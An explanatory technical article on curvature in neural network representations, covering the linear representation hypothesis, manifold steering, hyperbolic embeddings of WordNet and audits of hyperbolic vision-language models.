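# Curved and non-Euclidean geometry in neural network representations, and what it says about behaviour

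## What does it mean for a representation to be curved?

A neural network turns its input, such as text, images or sound, into lists of numbers. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, holds 768 numbers for each piece of text at each of its 12 layers. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space. Researchers can therefore use geometry to study what the network has learned, such as which inputs have nearby points and whether the points for related inputs fall along a line, around a ring or on a more complicated surface.

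Many of the arrangements that researchers have found this way are curved. Other researchers have built curvature in from the start by training networks whose internal space is non-Euclidean. Both lines of work bear on AI safety because the most common methods for reading a model's internal state, or editing it to change the model's behaviour, assume that concepts lie along straight lines. But researchers use "curved" to mean several different things, and a result about one often implies nothing about the others.

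### Directions in representation space

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. A layer's activations are points in a space called a representation space. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyses transformers in terms of the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. If x is the vector before a layer and f is the layer's computation, the vector afterwards is x + f(x). After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

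An embedding is a learned assignment of items to points. A language model's first step is to look up a point for each token. Some systems learn only an embedding, for example of the nouns in a dictionary.

To find out what activations contain, researchers often train a probe, a small model that reads a property from them. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each number in the activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Steering means changing an activation partway through the network and running the later layers on the result. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the usual method using the example of truthfulness. Researchers average the activations for several true statements, subtract the average for similar false statements, and add the resulting vector to the model's activations. This is linear steering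 because it moves the activation along a straight line.

Both techniques rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the view that a network encodes concepts as directions in representation space, with distance along a direction giving the strength of the concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the phrase's popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and co-workers. They counted 11 new papers using it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also found that people mean different things by it. In the strong version, networks represent all their features as directions, so a single counterexample would refute it. The weak version, that networks represent some features this way, is very hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify one model, one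 layer, one feature and one dataset whenever they make such a claim, so that the claim is falsifiable.

The word "linear" is also ambiguous. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported that some language models represent the days of the week around a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so the weekday is linear in the sense that it occupies a two-dimensional subspace, but no single direction can represent it. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argued that the claim worth defending, and the one that matters for interpretability, is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, which never required each feature to be a single direction. On this reading, a ring is allowed if each of its points lies on a ray from a common zero point. Moving along a ray changes how strongly the model represents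 a given day, such as Tuesday, and moving to another ray changes the day. The weekday circle therefore refutes the strong hypothesis as Lee and colleagues state it but is compatible with Olah's version.

### Metrics and geodesics

Whether a path is straight, and how long it is, depends on how one measures length. A Riemannian metric is a rule that gives the length of a small step at each point of a space, and the rule may change from point to point. In coordinates it is a matrix G(x) at each point x, and a small step dx has length √(dxᵀ G(x) dx). To get the length of a whole path γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, one adds up the small steps:

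L(γ) = ∫₀¹ √( γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t) ) dt

Here γ′(t) is the velocity along the path. If G is the identity matrix everywhere, the length is the ordinary one from Pythagoras's theorem, and the space is Euclidean, or flat. A geodesic is a locally shortest path under a given metric. Geodesics are straight lines in flat space and arcs of great circles on a globe.

Changing the metric can change the shortest route between two points without moving either point. For example, suppose lengths are doubled inside a disc of radius 1 on a flat plane (G is four times the identity there). The straight path through the disc's centre then has length 4, while the path halfway around the outside of the rim has length π, or about 3.14. The shortest route between two opposite points on the rim therefore goes around the disc instead of straight across it.

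Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that none of the hypothesis's usual formulations requires lengths or angles, yet much of the evidence for it consists of lengths and angles. Such evidence can mislead in attention, the part of a transformer layer that moves information between tokens. Each token has a "query" vector and a "key" vector, and in the standard design only the dot products between queries and keys matter. If we multiply all the queries by any invertible matrix and make the compensating change to the keys, the model computes the same function, but a circle of queries may become a long thin ellipse. Straight lines stay straight and curves stay curved under this change, so it is safer to claim that a set of points bends than to claim how sharply it bends. The residual stream, where much of the work on curved shapes is done,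 does not allow this particular change.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic curvature

Extrinsic curvature is the bending of a curve or surface within a larger space. For a curve, it is the rate at which the direction of travel turns per unit of distance, so a circle of radius R has curvature 1/R everywhere and a straight line has zero. If v and a are the first and second derivatives of the curve, the curvature is

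κ = √( [(v·v)(a·a) − (v·a)²] / (v·v)³ )

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) applied this formula to a one-dimensional curve as it passes through the layers of a deep network.

Intrinsic curvature can be detected from distances measured within the surface. Rolling a sheet of paper into a cylinder bends it in the surrounding space but doesn't change distances or angles measured along the paper, so the cylinder has extrinsic curvature but no intrinsic curvature. On a sphere, a path from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round the equator and straight back to the pole forms a triangle with three right angles. Its angles add up to 270 degrees, compared with 180 for a triangle on flat paper. The intrinsic curvature at a point is the limit of 3(2πr − C(r))/(πr³) as r shrinks to zero, where C(r) is the circumference of a circle centred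 on that point and r is its radius measured along the surface. This is positive on a sphere, where the circumference is less than 2πr, and negative on a saddle, where it is greater. Gauss proved in 1827 that this quantity depends only on the surface's metric.

### Seven days on a circle

If the seven days of the week lie at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1 in a flat plane, neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. We can measure the distance between two days along the circle or straight through its interior.

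| Days apart | Distance along the arc | Straight-line distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 1.95 | 1.38 |

For neighbouring days, the choice between arc and chord hardly matters. For Monday and Thursday, the arc is 38% longer than the chord. The arc's midpoint is between Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.45 from each, while the chord's midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle and at least 0.80 from every day. Steering a model from Monday to Thursday in a straight line therefore moves its activations through a region far from any day. Manifold steering is meant to avoid this by moving activations along the fitted curve.

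The circle's extrinsic curvature is 1, but its intrinsic curvature is zero, as it is for every one-dimensional curve, however contorted. Each point on a curve can be labelled by its distance along the curve from a starting point, and distances within the curve are then differences between labels, as on a straight ruler. Moving along the weekday circle eventually leads back to Monday, which shows that the curve closes up, but this is a fact about topology. No local measurement within the curve would reveal a bend. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021), a neuroscience review, distinguishes intrinsic from embedding dimension in a similar way. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates any point on it, but its embedding dimension is at least two, and three or more if the ring is warped.

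Real weekday rings are close to this ideal but don't match it exactly. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between consecutive days in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

### Four uses of the word

Some researchers choose a curved space before training, usually hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature. The volume of a ball in this space grows exponentially with its radius. In the best-known case, cited by Lee and colleagues, Nickel and Kiela showed in 2017 that hyperbolic embeddings capture tree-like hierarchies more efficiently than Euclidean ones in low dimensions. This curvature is intrinsic, but because researchers build it into the distance formula, its presence isn't evidence that the trained network benefits from it.

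Others take an ordinary network and compute a new metric for its representation space. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this. A density metric makes steps short where the model's natural activations are common and long where they are rare, so geodesics avoid empty regions, much as the shortest route above avoided the disc. A pullback metric measures a step by its effects later in the network, for instance on the model's output probabilities. If J is the matrix of partial derivatives of those later quantities with respect to the activation, and distances between the later quantities are Euclidean, then G = JᵀJ. Steps that change the later quantities a lot are long, and steps that barely change them have length close to zero.

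A metric computed from a network can still be flat. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) illustrates the pullback metric with a network that classifies points on a circle, and finds that the circle is stretched around the decision boundaries. A circle is one-dimensional, so stretching it cannot give it intrinsic curvature. *Curved Inference* (2025) uses the metric UᵀU, where U is the unembedding matrix. Because U is the same at every point, this metric describes a flat space in skewed coordinates, with straight lines as geodesics. When a metric does vary, the curvature depends on both the metric and the points. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) makes this explicit for language models, noting that curvature measured with Euclidean lengths does not in general determine curvature under a pullback metric. Intrinsic dimension, however, is the same under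 both metrics as long as the map to the later layers does not collapse any direction.

The circles and helices that researchers report in trained language models are bent sets of points in a flat space. When such a set is smooth and holds the activations that a model uses for the values of one concept, it is called a feature manifold. No one designs the bend, and researchers measure it with the ordinary Euclidean metric. Interpretability papers most often use "curved" in this sense, and the curvature of a ring or helix is wholly extrinsic. Two-dimensional feature manifolds could also have intrinsic curvature. Wurgaft and colleagues found that one model's activations for the positions on a 5-by-5 grid formed a roughly hemispherical sheet, though their experiments on distances and steering do not depend on the sheet's intrinsic curvature.

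The word has a further use, for the route that an activation takes from layer to layer. Write hₗ for the activation after layer l and vₗ = hₗ − hₗ₋₁ for the step that the layer adds. The turning angle at layer l is

θₗ = arccos( vₗ · vₗ₊₁ / (|vₗ| |vₗ₊₁|) )

and researchers usually average it over the layers. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) pairs this average with a length-to-chord ratio, the total length of the route divided by the straight-line distance from its start to its end. On the weekday circle, going from Monday to Thursday in three straight hops gives a ratio of 1.34.

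Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measured turning angles in three small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on 150 short prompts. They first averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of the prompt. Prompts that called for reasoning or analogy produced mean angles of 0.71 to 0.83 radians (41 to 48 degrees), against 0.27 to 0.31 radians (15 to 18 degrees) for prompts that only varied the wording of a phrase. They suggest that the angle reflects the complexity of the computation, but the two sets of prompts also differ in vocabulary and form, and either might account for some of the gap. Turning angles also depend on how finely the layers divide the path. For example, a circle sampled at 7 points turns by 51 degrees at each point, while the same circle sampled at 14 points turns by 26. This affects comparisons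 between models with different numbers of layers, such as 12 and 28, but not comparisons between tasks within one model.

Some papers infer curved spaces from bent routes without justifying the inference. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) counted sharp and shallow turns in layer-to-layer routes, found more of both than in randomised routes, and took this as exploratory evidence of curvature in the embedding space. The comparison supports the claim that the turns are not random, but it doesn't show that the space is curved, because routes through flat space can also bend. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same turning-angle formula to a different route, from each token to the next within a single layer.

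### From geometry to safety

An argument that curvature matters for safety has three links, and each needs its own evidence.

A representation is curved only if the model's activations have that geometry. Plotting averages is not enough to show this, because a plot of seven averages contains only seven points. Gupta and colleagues stress that researchers interpolate the smooth curve through those points, and that the model may never produce an activation between them. A claim of curvature must also name the kind of curvature, the layer and the metric, so that other researchers know what to look for.

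A curved representation helps explain a model's behaviour only if the model uses it. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use, and a probe can establish only the first. Information may sit in the activations, perhaps because the training text has that structure, while the model computes its answer by another route. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Feucht and co-workers, in which a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the computation. To get evidence of use, researchers can intervene by changing the position on the curve, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the output changes as the geometry predicts.

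Goodfire expects methods that respect the geometry of a model's representations to bring more reliable control and safer AI, but the example it works through is a small model that predicts the motion of a car in a simulated valley. Weekdays and toy cars are convenient examples because everyone knows the right shape in advance, whereas nobody knows what shape honesty should have. Straight lines also already work well for some safety-relevant behaviour. Yao and colleagues discuss earlier work by Arditi and co-workers on a model's refusal of requests, where adding a single vector to the activations and removing its direction from them were both effective. A curved method has to do better than these linear interventions on behaviour that matters for safety, and on prompts that its designers did not pick.

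## How do hyperbolic embeddings store a hierarchy?

Many kinds of data form a hierarchy, such as a biological classification or a dictionary's chain from "poodle" to "dog" to "animal". An embedding stores a hierarchy by giving each item a point, with related items close together and unrelated ones far apart. This quickly becomes difficult in flat space, because a tree needs more room at each level than flat space has. Hyperbolic space has enough room, and researchers choose its intrinsic curvature before training.

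### Room for the branches

Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, make the case by counting. If the root of a tree has b + 1 children and every other node has b, there are (b + 1)bˡ⁻¹ nodes at level l. Suppose we put the root at the centre of a disc and the nodes at level l on a circle of radius l. A circle of radius r has length 2πr in the flat plane. In a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1 its length is 2π sinh r, where sinh r = (eʳ − e⁻ʳ)/2, so it grows exponentially. For b = 2, the space available to each node is:

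| Level | Nodes | Flat plane | Hyperbolic plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.09 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 48 | 0.65 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 1,536 | 0.04 | 45 |

At level 10 of the flat tree, each node is 1 away from its parent but only 0.04 from its two neighbours on the circle, one of which has a different parent. Distance is therefore no longer a reliable guide to which nodes are related. Adding dimensions helps, since the volume of a flat ball grows like rⁿ in n dimensions, but the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth and eventually exceeds any fixed power of r.

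### The Poincaré ball and the Lorentz model

To compute with hyperbolic space, we need coordinates for it. The Poincaré ball uses the points inside a ball of radius 1, with the Riemannian metric G(x) = (2/(1 − |x|²))² I, where I is the identity matrix. A small step at the centre counts for twice its Euclidean length, while the same step at radius 0.9 counts for 10.5 times and at radius 0.99 for 100 times. The boundary is infinitely far away. The distance between two points u and v is

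d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2|u − v|² / ((1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²)) )

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. Geodesics are either diameters of the ball or circular arcs that meet the boundary at right angles. The arcs bend towards the centre because steps are shorter there.

The Lorentz model describes the same space with one extra coordinate. It replaces the ordinary dot product with

⟨x, y⟩ = −x₀y₀ + x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ

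and uses the points with ⟨x, x⟩ = −1 and x₀ > 0, which form a bowl-shaped surface. The distance between two points is arcosh(−⟨x, y⟩). To convert a point to the Poincaré ball, we drop x₀ and divide the other coordinates by x₀ + 1. Nickel and Kiela (2018), in *Learning Continuous Hierarchies in the Lorentz Model of Hyperbolic Geometry*, recommend this version for training because its distance formula has no fraction whose denominator approaches zero near the boundary. They still use the Poincaré disc for pictures.

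### Two points at right angles

Suppose two points, u and v, lie at radius 0.9 in the Poincaré disc, in perpendicular directions from the centre. Then |u − v|² is 1.62 and each factor in the denominator of the distance formula is 0.19, so the distance between them is arcosh(90.75), or 5.20. In the Lorentz model the points are (9.53, 9.47, 0) and (9.53, 0, 9.47), and the distance is again arcosh(90.75). The route from one point to the other through the centre has length 5.89, only 13% longer than the shortest path.

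| Radius | Shortest path | Route through the centre | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.20 | 5.89 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 9.89 | 10.59 | 7% |
| 0.999 | 14.51 | 15.20 | 5% |
| Any radius r, flat space | 1.41r | 2r | 41% |

In a tree, the only route between two branches runs up to their common ancestor and down again. Similarly, in hyperbolic space, the shortest route between two points far from the centre is almost as long as the route through the centre. If the points lie at right angles to each other as seen from the centre, going through the centre never adds more than ln 2, or about 0.69, however far out they are. For directions separated by an angle θ, the limit is −2 ln sin(θ/2), which is 4.9 for an angle of 10 degrees. Branches that leave the centre in similar directions therefore have to extend further before the distances between them are close to those in a tree.

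Flat space cannot exactly reproduce the distances in even a very small tree. Suppose a parent has three children, each at distance 1 from it and so at distance 2 from one another. Every pair of children would have to lie on a straight line with the parent in the middle, which is impossible for three children in any number of dimensions. If we spread the children evenly, 120 degrees apart, the distance between two of them is 1.73, or 13% too short. The same arrangement in the hyperbolic plane gives 1.79, which is only slightly better. But if we make each edge 5 units long, the hyperbolic distance is 9.71 instead of 10, an error of 3%. In flat space the error stays at 13% however long the edges are, because every distance grows in proportion.

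*Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) analyses a construction by Sarkar that applies this idea to a whole tree. It puts the root at the centre of the disc and spaces its children evenly around it. It then takes each child in turn and moves it to the centre with a reflection that preserves hyperbolic distances. It spaces that child's children around it, leaving a gap for the parent, and reflects everything back. With long enough edges, the distances come as close as we like to those in the tree. The construction uses two dimensions and needs no training.

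The guarantee covers only trees. A loop is harder to embed because turning it into a tree means cutting it somewhere. If we cut a ring of the seven days of the week between Sunday and Monday, those two days end up six steps apart instead of one.

### Training on WordNet

WordNet is a database of English that records when one noun is a kind of another. Nickel and Kiela used 82,115 nouns and all 743,241 "is a kind of" relations among them, including indirect ones such as poodle to animal. Their method used only which pairs of nouns were related, not the direction of each relation or the number of levels between the nouns.

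They started every noun near the centre of the ball. For each related pair (u, v), they sampled ten nouns unrelated to u and adjusted the points to increase

e^(−d(u,v)) / Σ e^(−d(u,v′))

where the sum runs over v and the unrelated nouns. This pulls u closer to v than to the others. They multiplied each ordinary gradient by (1 − |x|²)²/4 to allow for the metric, so points near the boundary moved in very small Euclidean steps.

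For each noun, they then ranked the other nouns by distance and scored the ranking by mean average precision (MAP), which is 1 if every related noun comes ahead of every unrelated one. With five dimensions, the hyperbolic embedding scored 0.823 and a Euclidean one 0.024. With 200 dimensions, the scores were 0.870 and 0.168. When they held back some of the relations during training and tested on those, the hyperbolic embedding scored 0.825 with five dimensions, and the Euclidean one scored only 0.490 with 200.

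In the 2017 paper, the smallest embedding of the full WordNet noun hierarchy had five dimensions, and the well-known two-dimensional picture covers only mammals. Later accounts sometimes overstate what the paper achieved. In their survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025) credit it with a two-dimensional hyperbolic embedding of the nouns that beat a 200-dimensional Euclidean one. Nickel and Kiela reported two-dimensional scores for all the nouns in 2018. The Poincaré version had a MAP of 0.118, below the 0.168 of the 200-dimensional Euclidean embedding, although it did better on average rank. The Lorentz version had a MAP of 0.305. The Poincaré and Lorentz versions describe the same space, so the difference between their scores must come from the training procedure.

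Although the training data did not specify which noun in a related pair was more general, general nouns tended to end up near the centre because they are related to many others and have to be close to all of them. In the 2018 experiments, the correlation between a noun's distance from the centre and its level in the hierarchy was 0.57 to 0.60 with five or ten dimensions, which is too weak to determine which of two nouns is more general.

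### Entailment cones

Distance is symmetric, so it cannot show that a poodle is a dog but a dog need not be a poodle. Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, solve this by giving each point x a cone that opens outwards, away from the centre. An item y counts as a kind of x if its point lies inside x's cone. More precisely, the geodesic from x to y must leave x at an angle of at most

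ψ(x) = arcsin( K(1 − |x|²)/|x| )

from the outward direction, where K is a constant. With K = 0.1, this angle is 82 degrees at radius 0.1, 8.6 degrees at radius 0.5 and 1.2 degrees at radius 0.9. General concepts near the centre therefore have wide cones and specific ones have narrow cones.

The formula follows from a requirement that the cones nest. If poodle lies in the cone of dog, the whole cone of poodle must lie there too, so that anything that is a poodle is also a dog. Ganea and colleagues prove that |x| sin ψ(x)/(1 − |x|²) must not increase as x moves outwards if the cones are to nest. Holding it constant at K gives the widest cones allowed. They also prove that no cone can open more than 90 degrees to either side of its axis. A cone at the centre would have to open wider than that to contain everything, so the method places no points in a small ball around the centre. *Inferring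 Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora via Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2019) adapts the cones to the Lorentz model.

Ganea and colleagues tested whether the cones could predict relations missing from the training data. They always trained on the direct links between a noun and its parent, and varied the share of indirect links. The scores below are F1 scores for five-dimensional embeddings. F1 combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of true links that were predicted. The Poincaré embedding has no cones, so they scored each pair by the distance between its nouns, adjusted for how much closer one was to the centre than the other.

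| Method | No indirect links | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré embedding, adjusted distance | 29.4% | 70.2% | 83.6% |
| Euclidean cones | 28.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% |
| Hyperbolic cones | 29.2% | 80.1% | 92.8% |

When training included no indirect links, the hyperbolic cones did no better than the alternatives, so nesting alone was not enough for the model to learn that an ancestor's ancestor is also an ancestor. When training included some indirect links, the hyperbolic cones did clearly better. However, Euclidean cones did equally well when their training started from a Poincaré embedding. Flat space therefore had a solution of similar quality with the same number of dimensions, but training from a Euclidean starting point did not find it. Some of the benefit of hyperbolic geometry in this experiment was that it led training to a good arrangement.

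### How well do flat embeddings do?

*Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph* (Bansal and Benton, 2021) reran the 2017 experiment with its released code. The hyperbolic scores were similar to those originally reported, but the Euclidean scores were very different at about 50 dimensions and above.

| MAP by number of dimensions | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
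|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré, 2017 | 0.823 | 0.851 | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Poincaré, 2021 rerun | 0.856 | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Euclidean, 2017 | 0.024 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.140 | 0.168 |
| Euclidean, 2021 rerun | 0.027 | 0.045 | 0.112 | 0.889 | 0.922 |

They suspected that the original Euclidean points had been confined to a ball of radius 1, which the Poincaré model requires but flat space does not. In their rerun, 100-dimensional Euclidean embeddings had a MAP of 0.112 with that limit and 0.923 when the limit was a radius of 5. The original authors attributed the discrepancy to a regularisation method, without giving details. The rerun tested only the reconstruction of known relations, so it doesn't show how well a properly trained Euclidean embedding would predict relations held back from training.

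The advantage of hyperbolic embeddings on this task is therefore that they need fewer dimensions. Five hyperbolic dimensions perform about as well as 50 Euclidean ones, and with 20 or fewer Euclidean dimensions the embedding fails almost completely. This matters when storage is limited, but GPT-2 Small already has 768 dimensions.

Better training can also narrow the gap at low dimensions. *Hierarchical Retrieval* (You, Jayaram and colleagues, 2025) gives each WordNet noun two Euclidean vectors, one for when it is the query and one for when it is a possible answer. The task is to find all of a noun's ancestors. The paper proves that vectors that solve this kind of task exist if the number of dimensions is roughly proportional to the number of ancestors per item times the logarithm of the number of items. The proof gives every item a random answer vector and makes each query vector the sum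 of the answer vectors it should retrieve. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the sum has a large dot product only with the vectors that were added to make it.

With 16 dimensions and the same training data, a hyperbolic embedding found 45.4% of the correct answers and a Euclidean one found 43.0%. A second stage of training on distant ancestors raised the Euclidean score to 60.1%, which shows that a change in training can matter more than a change in geometry. The comparison does not show that flat space is better, because You and colleagues did not give the hyperbolic embedding this second stage. With 64 dimensions, the improved Euclidean method reached 92.3%.

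All of these scores measure ranking or retrieval, but the case for hyperbolic space is strongest when the distances themselves matter. An embedding can rank relatives correctly and still get the distances badly wrong. De Sa and colleagues measured both ranking and distance error on an evolutionary tree of mosses. Principal component analysis, a standard Euclidean method, had a perfect MAP of 1.0, but its distances were off by 75% on average. Sarkar's construction had the same MAP, with an average error of 0.6%.

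### The price in precision

Low-dimensional hyperbolic embeddings need high numerical precision. Sarkar's construction needs long edges, which push points towards the boundary of the disc, where a computer must distinguish a radius of 0.999999 from one of 0.9999999. De Sa and colleagues show that representing a distance of d takes about d bits in hyperbolic space, compared with about log d in flat space. Changing coordinates does not avoid this, because a hyperbolic ball contains exponentially many distinguishable places and a computer needs enough bits to give each one a different label.

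For WordNet, the construction reached a MAP of 0.989 in two dimensions but needed almost 500 bits for each coordinate. With ten dimensions, 32 bits were enough. The two-dimensional embedding therefore takes up more memory, about 1,000 bits per noun compared with 320. The number of bits grows in proportion to the longest path in the tree but only with the logarithm of the largest number of branches at a node. Hyperbolic space therefore suits short, bushy hierarchies much better than long chains.

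Trained embeddings have the same limit. Nickel and Kiela kept every point at least 0.00001 inside the boundary to avoid numerical errors, so no point could be more than a hyperbolic distance of about 12 from the centre.

### From storage to behaviour

In theory, any tree can be embedded with low distortion in a few hyperbolic dimensions, given enough numerical precision. In practice, training may not find that embedding, and a network may not be able to compute with the points without losing their structure. *Fast and Geometrically Grounded Lorentz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that existing network layers in the Lorentz model lose the efficiency at embedding hierarchies that motivates using hyperbolic space. Bansal and Benton also note mixed results when researchers use Poincaré embeddings as inputs to other tasks.

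The WordNet experiments started from a known hierarchy and measured how well the embedding stored it. For an ordinary language model, researchers first have to establish whether its activations are tree-like. Even a large model trained in hyperbolic space could place "poodle" correctly inside the cone of "dog" and still answer that a poodle is a cat, if its later layers did not use the cone.

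## Do networks built on hyperbolic space use its curvature?

In the WordNet experiments, training moved each noun's point directly. In a large model, a neural network computes the points, and most of that network uses ordinary Euclidean operations. Researchers have built hyperbolic versions of image and language models, and several score better than flat ones, but that doesn't show that the curvature caused the improvement. Many of these models can adjust the strength of their intrinsic curvature as they learn, and in the vision-language models, training reduces it to the lowest value the code allows.

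### Where the curvature enters

OpenAI's CLIP, the standard vision-language model, has one encoder for images and one for text. Training on captioned images teaches the encoders to give each image a vector similar to its caption's. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples. CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so it compares only their directions.

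MERU, which Desai and co-workers published in 2023, keeps the encoders and changes the last step. If an encoder outputs a vector v of length r, the exponential map sends it to the point in the Lorentz model with spatial coordinates

( sinh(√c r) / (√c r) ) v

where −c is the curvature. MERU compares images with captions by hyperbolic distance. It also adds an entailment loss, which penalises an image for lying outside the cone of its caption. The caption counts as the more general of the two because it could describe many images.

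HyCoCLIP, by Pal and co-workers, extends this to cropped regions of each image and the phrases that describe them. *PHyCLIP* (2025) divides the embedding among 64 hyperbolic spaces and adds up the distances, so that different spaces can hold different hierarchies.

Patil and colleagues distinguish four approaches for language models in their survey. The simplest maps a hyperbolic point x to flat space with the logarithmic map (the inverse of the exponential map), multiplies by an ordinary weight matrix M, and maps the result back, giving exp(M log(x)). Two such layers in a row give exp(M₂M₁ log(x)) because the maps between them cancel, so stacking these layers makes no further use of curvature.

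Fine-tuning methods such as HypLoRA freeze a pretrained model and train a small added module in hyperbolic space. Fully hyperbolic models such as HELM define their layers in hyperbolic space. Hierarchical Mamba gives a hyperbolic output to a state-space model, which processes text by updating a running summary instead of using attention.

### Scores against flat baselines

*ARGENT* (Huynh, Souri and colleagues, 2026) compares the zero-shot accuracy of four models on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. All four were trained on GRIT, a collection of 20.5 million captioned images. The paper's own hyperbolic model, also called ARGENT, builds on HyCoCLIP.

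| Model | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32.8% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| MERU | 32.6% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| HyCoCLIP | 37.3% | 43.1% | 43.9% |
| ARGENT | 38.8% | 44.0% | 45.6% |

MERU is the fairest test of the geometry because it is trained on the same captioned images as CLIP, and it scores slightly lower than CLIP at every model size. HyCoCLIP scores four to six points higher than CLIP, but it is also trained on crops and phrases that are not in CLIP's training data. Its lead could come from the extra data, the geometry or both.

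A flat model can also use distances and cones. Chou and Alam (2024), in *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, built one called EuCLIP, which compares points by squared Euclidean distance and has its own entailment loss. It reached 35.2% on ImageNet, against 34.7% for CLIP and 33.8% for the hyperbolic model MERU with the same training data. EuCLIP also differed from MERU in a normalisation layer and in squaring the distance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of geometry. But it shows that a model can match MERU's ImageNet accuracy without negative curvature.

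### How curved is the part that models use?

Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, audited seven checkpoints (sets of trained weights) that developers had released: three sizes of MERU, two of HyCoCLIP and two of PHyCLIP. The curvature parameter alone cannot settle whether a model uses hyperbolic geometry. A football pitch is flat for practical purposes although it lies on a globe, because it is small compared with the globe's radius. The audit therefore measures how far out the points lie relative to the curvature. It uses the dimensionless radius

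u = √c ρ

where ρ is the length of a point's spatial coordinates in the Lorentz model. The distortion factor is

H(u) = u / asinh(u)

where asinh is the inverse of sinh. Geometrically, H is the circumference of the hyperbolic circle through the point, centred on the origin, divided by the circumference of a flat circle of the same radius. A value of 1 means that the space is effectively flat out to that distance. The last column of the table gives the width of the entailment cone at each radius, measured from its axis to its edge.

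| u | Distortion, H − 1 | Half-angle of the cone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 90° |
| 0.25 | 1.0% | 53° |
| 0.37 | 2.2% | 33° |
| 0.84 | 10% | 14° |
| 1 | 13.5% | 12° |
| 2 | 39% | 6° |

Across the seven checkpoints, Kim and colleagues found average values of u from 0.10 to 0.28 for images and texts, and the largest value for any image was 0.37. They also compared the hyperbolic distances between pairs of embeddings with the straight-line distances between the same spatial coordinates. In the base-size MERU and HyCoCLIP, the median ratio of hyperbolic to straight-line distance was 0.998 to 0.999.

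In all seven checkpoints, the curvature parameter c was 0.1, the lowest value the training code permits. Chou and Alam had reported this collapse to the minimum in 2024. To test whether the limit constrained the models, Kim and colleagues retrained all three families on a 13-million-image copy of GRIT with the minimum lowered to 0.001. In the base-size HyCoCLIP, c fell to about 0.009 while the norms tripled, so u hardly changed, from 0.202 to 0.195. In MERU, u dropped from 0.30 to 0.18.

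Cutting HyCoCLIP's curvature parameter by a factor of ten changed its benchmark scores only a little and did no consistent harm. The model gained 1.0 to 1.6 points at matching images with captions on COCO, a standard test set, and lost 0.35 points on ImageNet.

### When a cone becomes a half-space

The half-angle of an entailment cone in these models is arcsin(2K/u), where u belongs to the more general item. The MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP families all set K to 0.1, so the half-angle is arcsin(0.2/u). The formula has no solution when u is below 0.2, so the code sets the half-angle to 90 degrees, and the cone is called saturated. The average caption had a u of 0.18 in the base-size MERU, 0.12 in HyCoCLIP and 0.14 in PHyCLIP. At least 97% of caption cones were saturated in every released checkpoint.

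A saturated cone is the half-space beyond a wall that passes through the caption's point at right angles to the line from the origin. Its width then no longer separates general captions from specific ones, because "a dog" and a description of a particular poodle on a particular beach both get 90 degrees.

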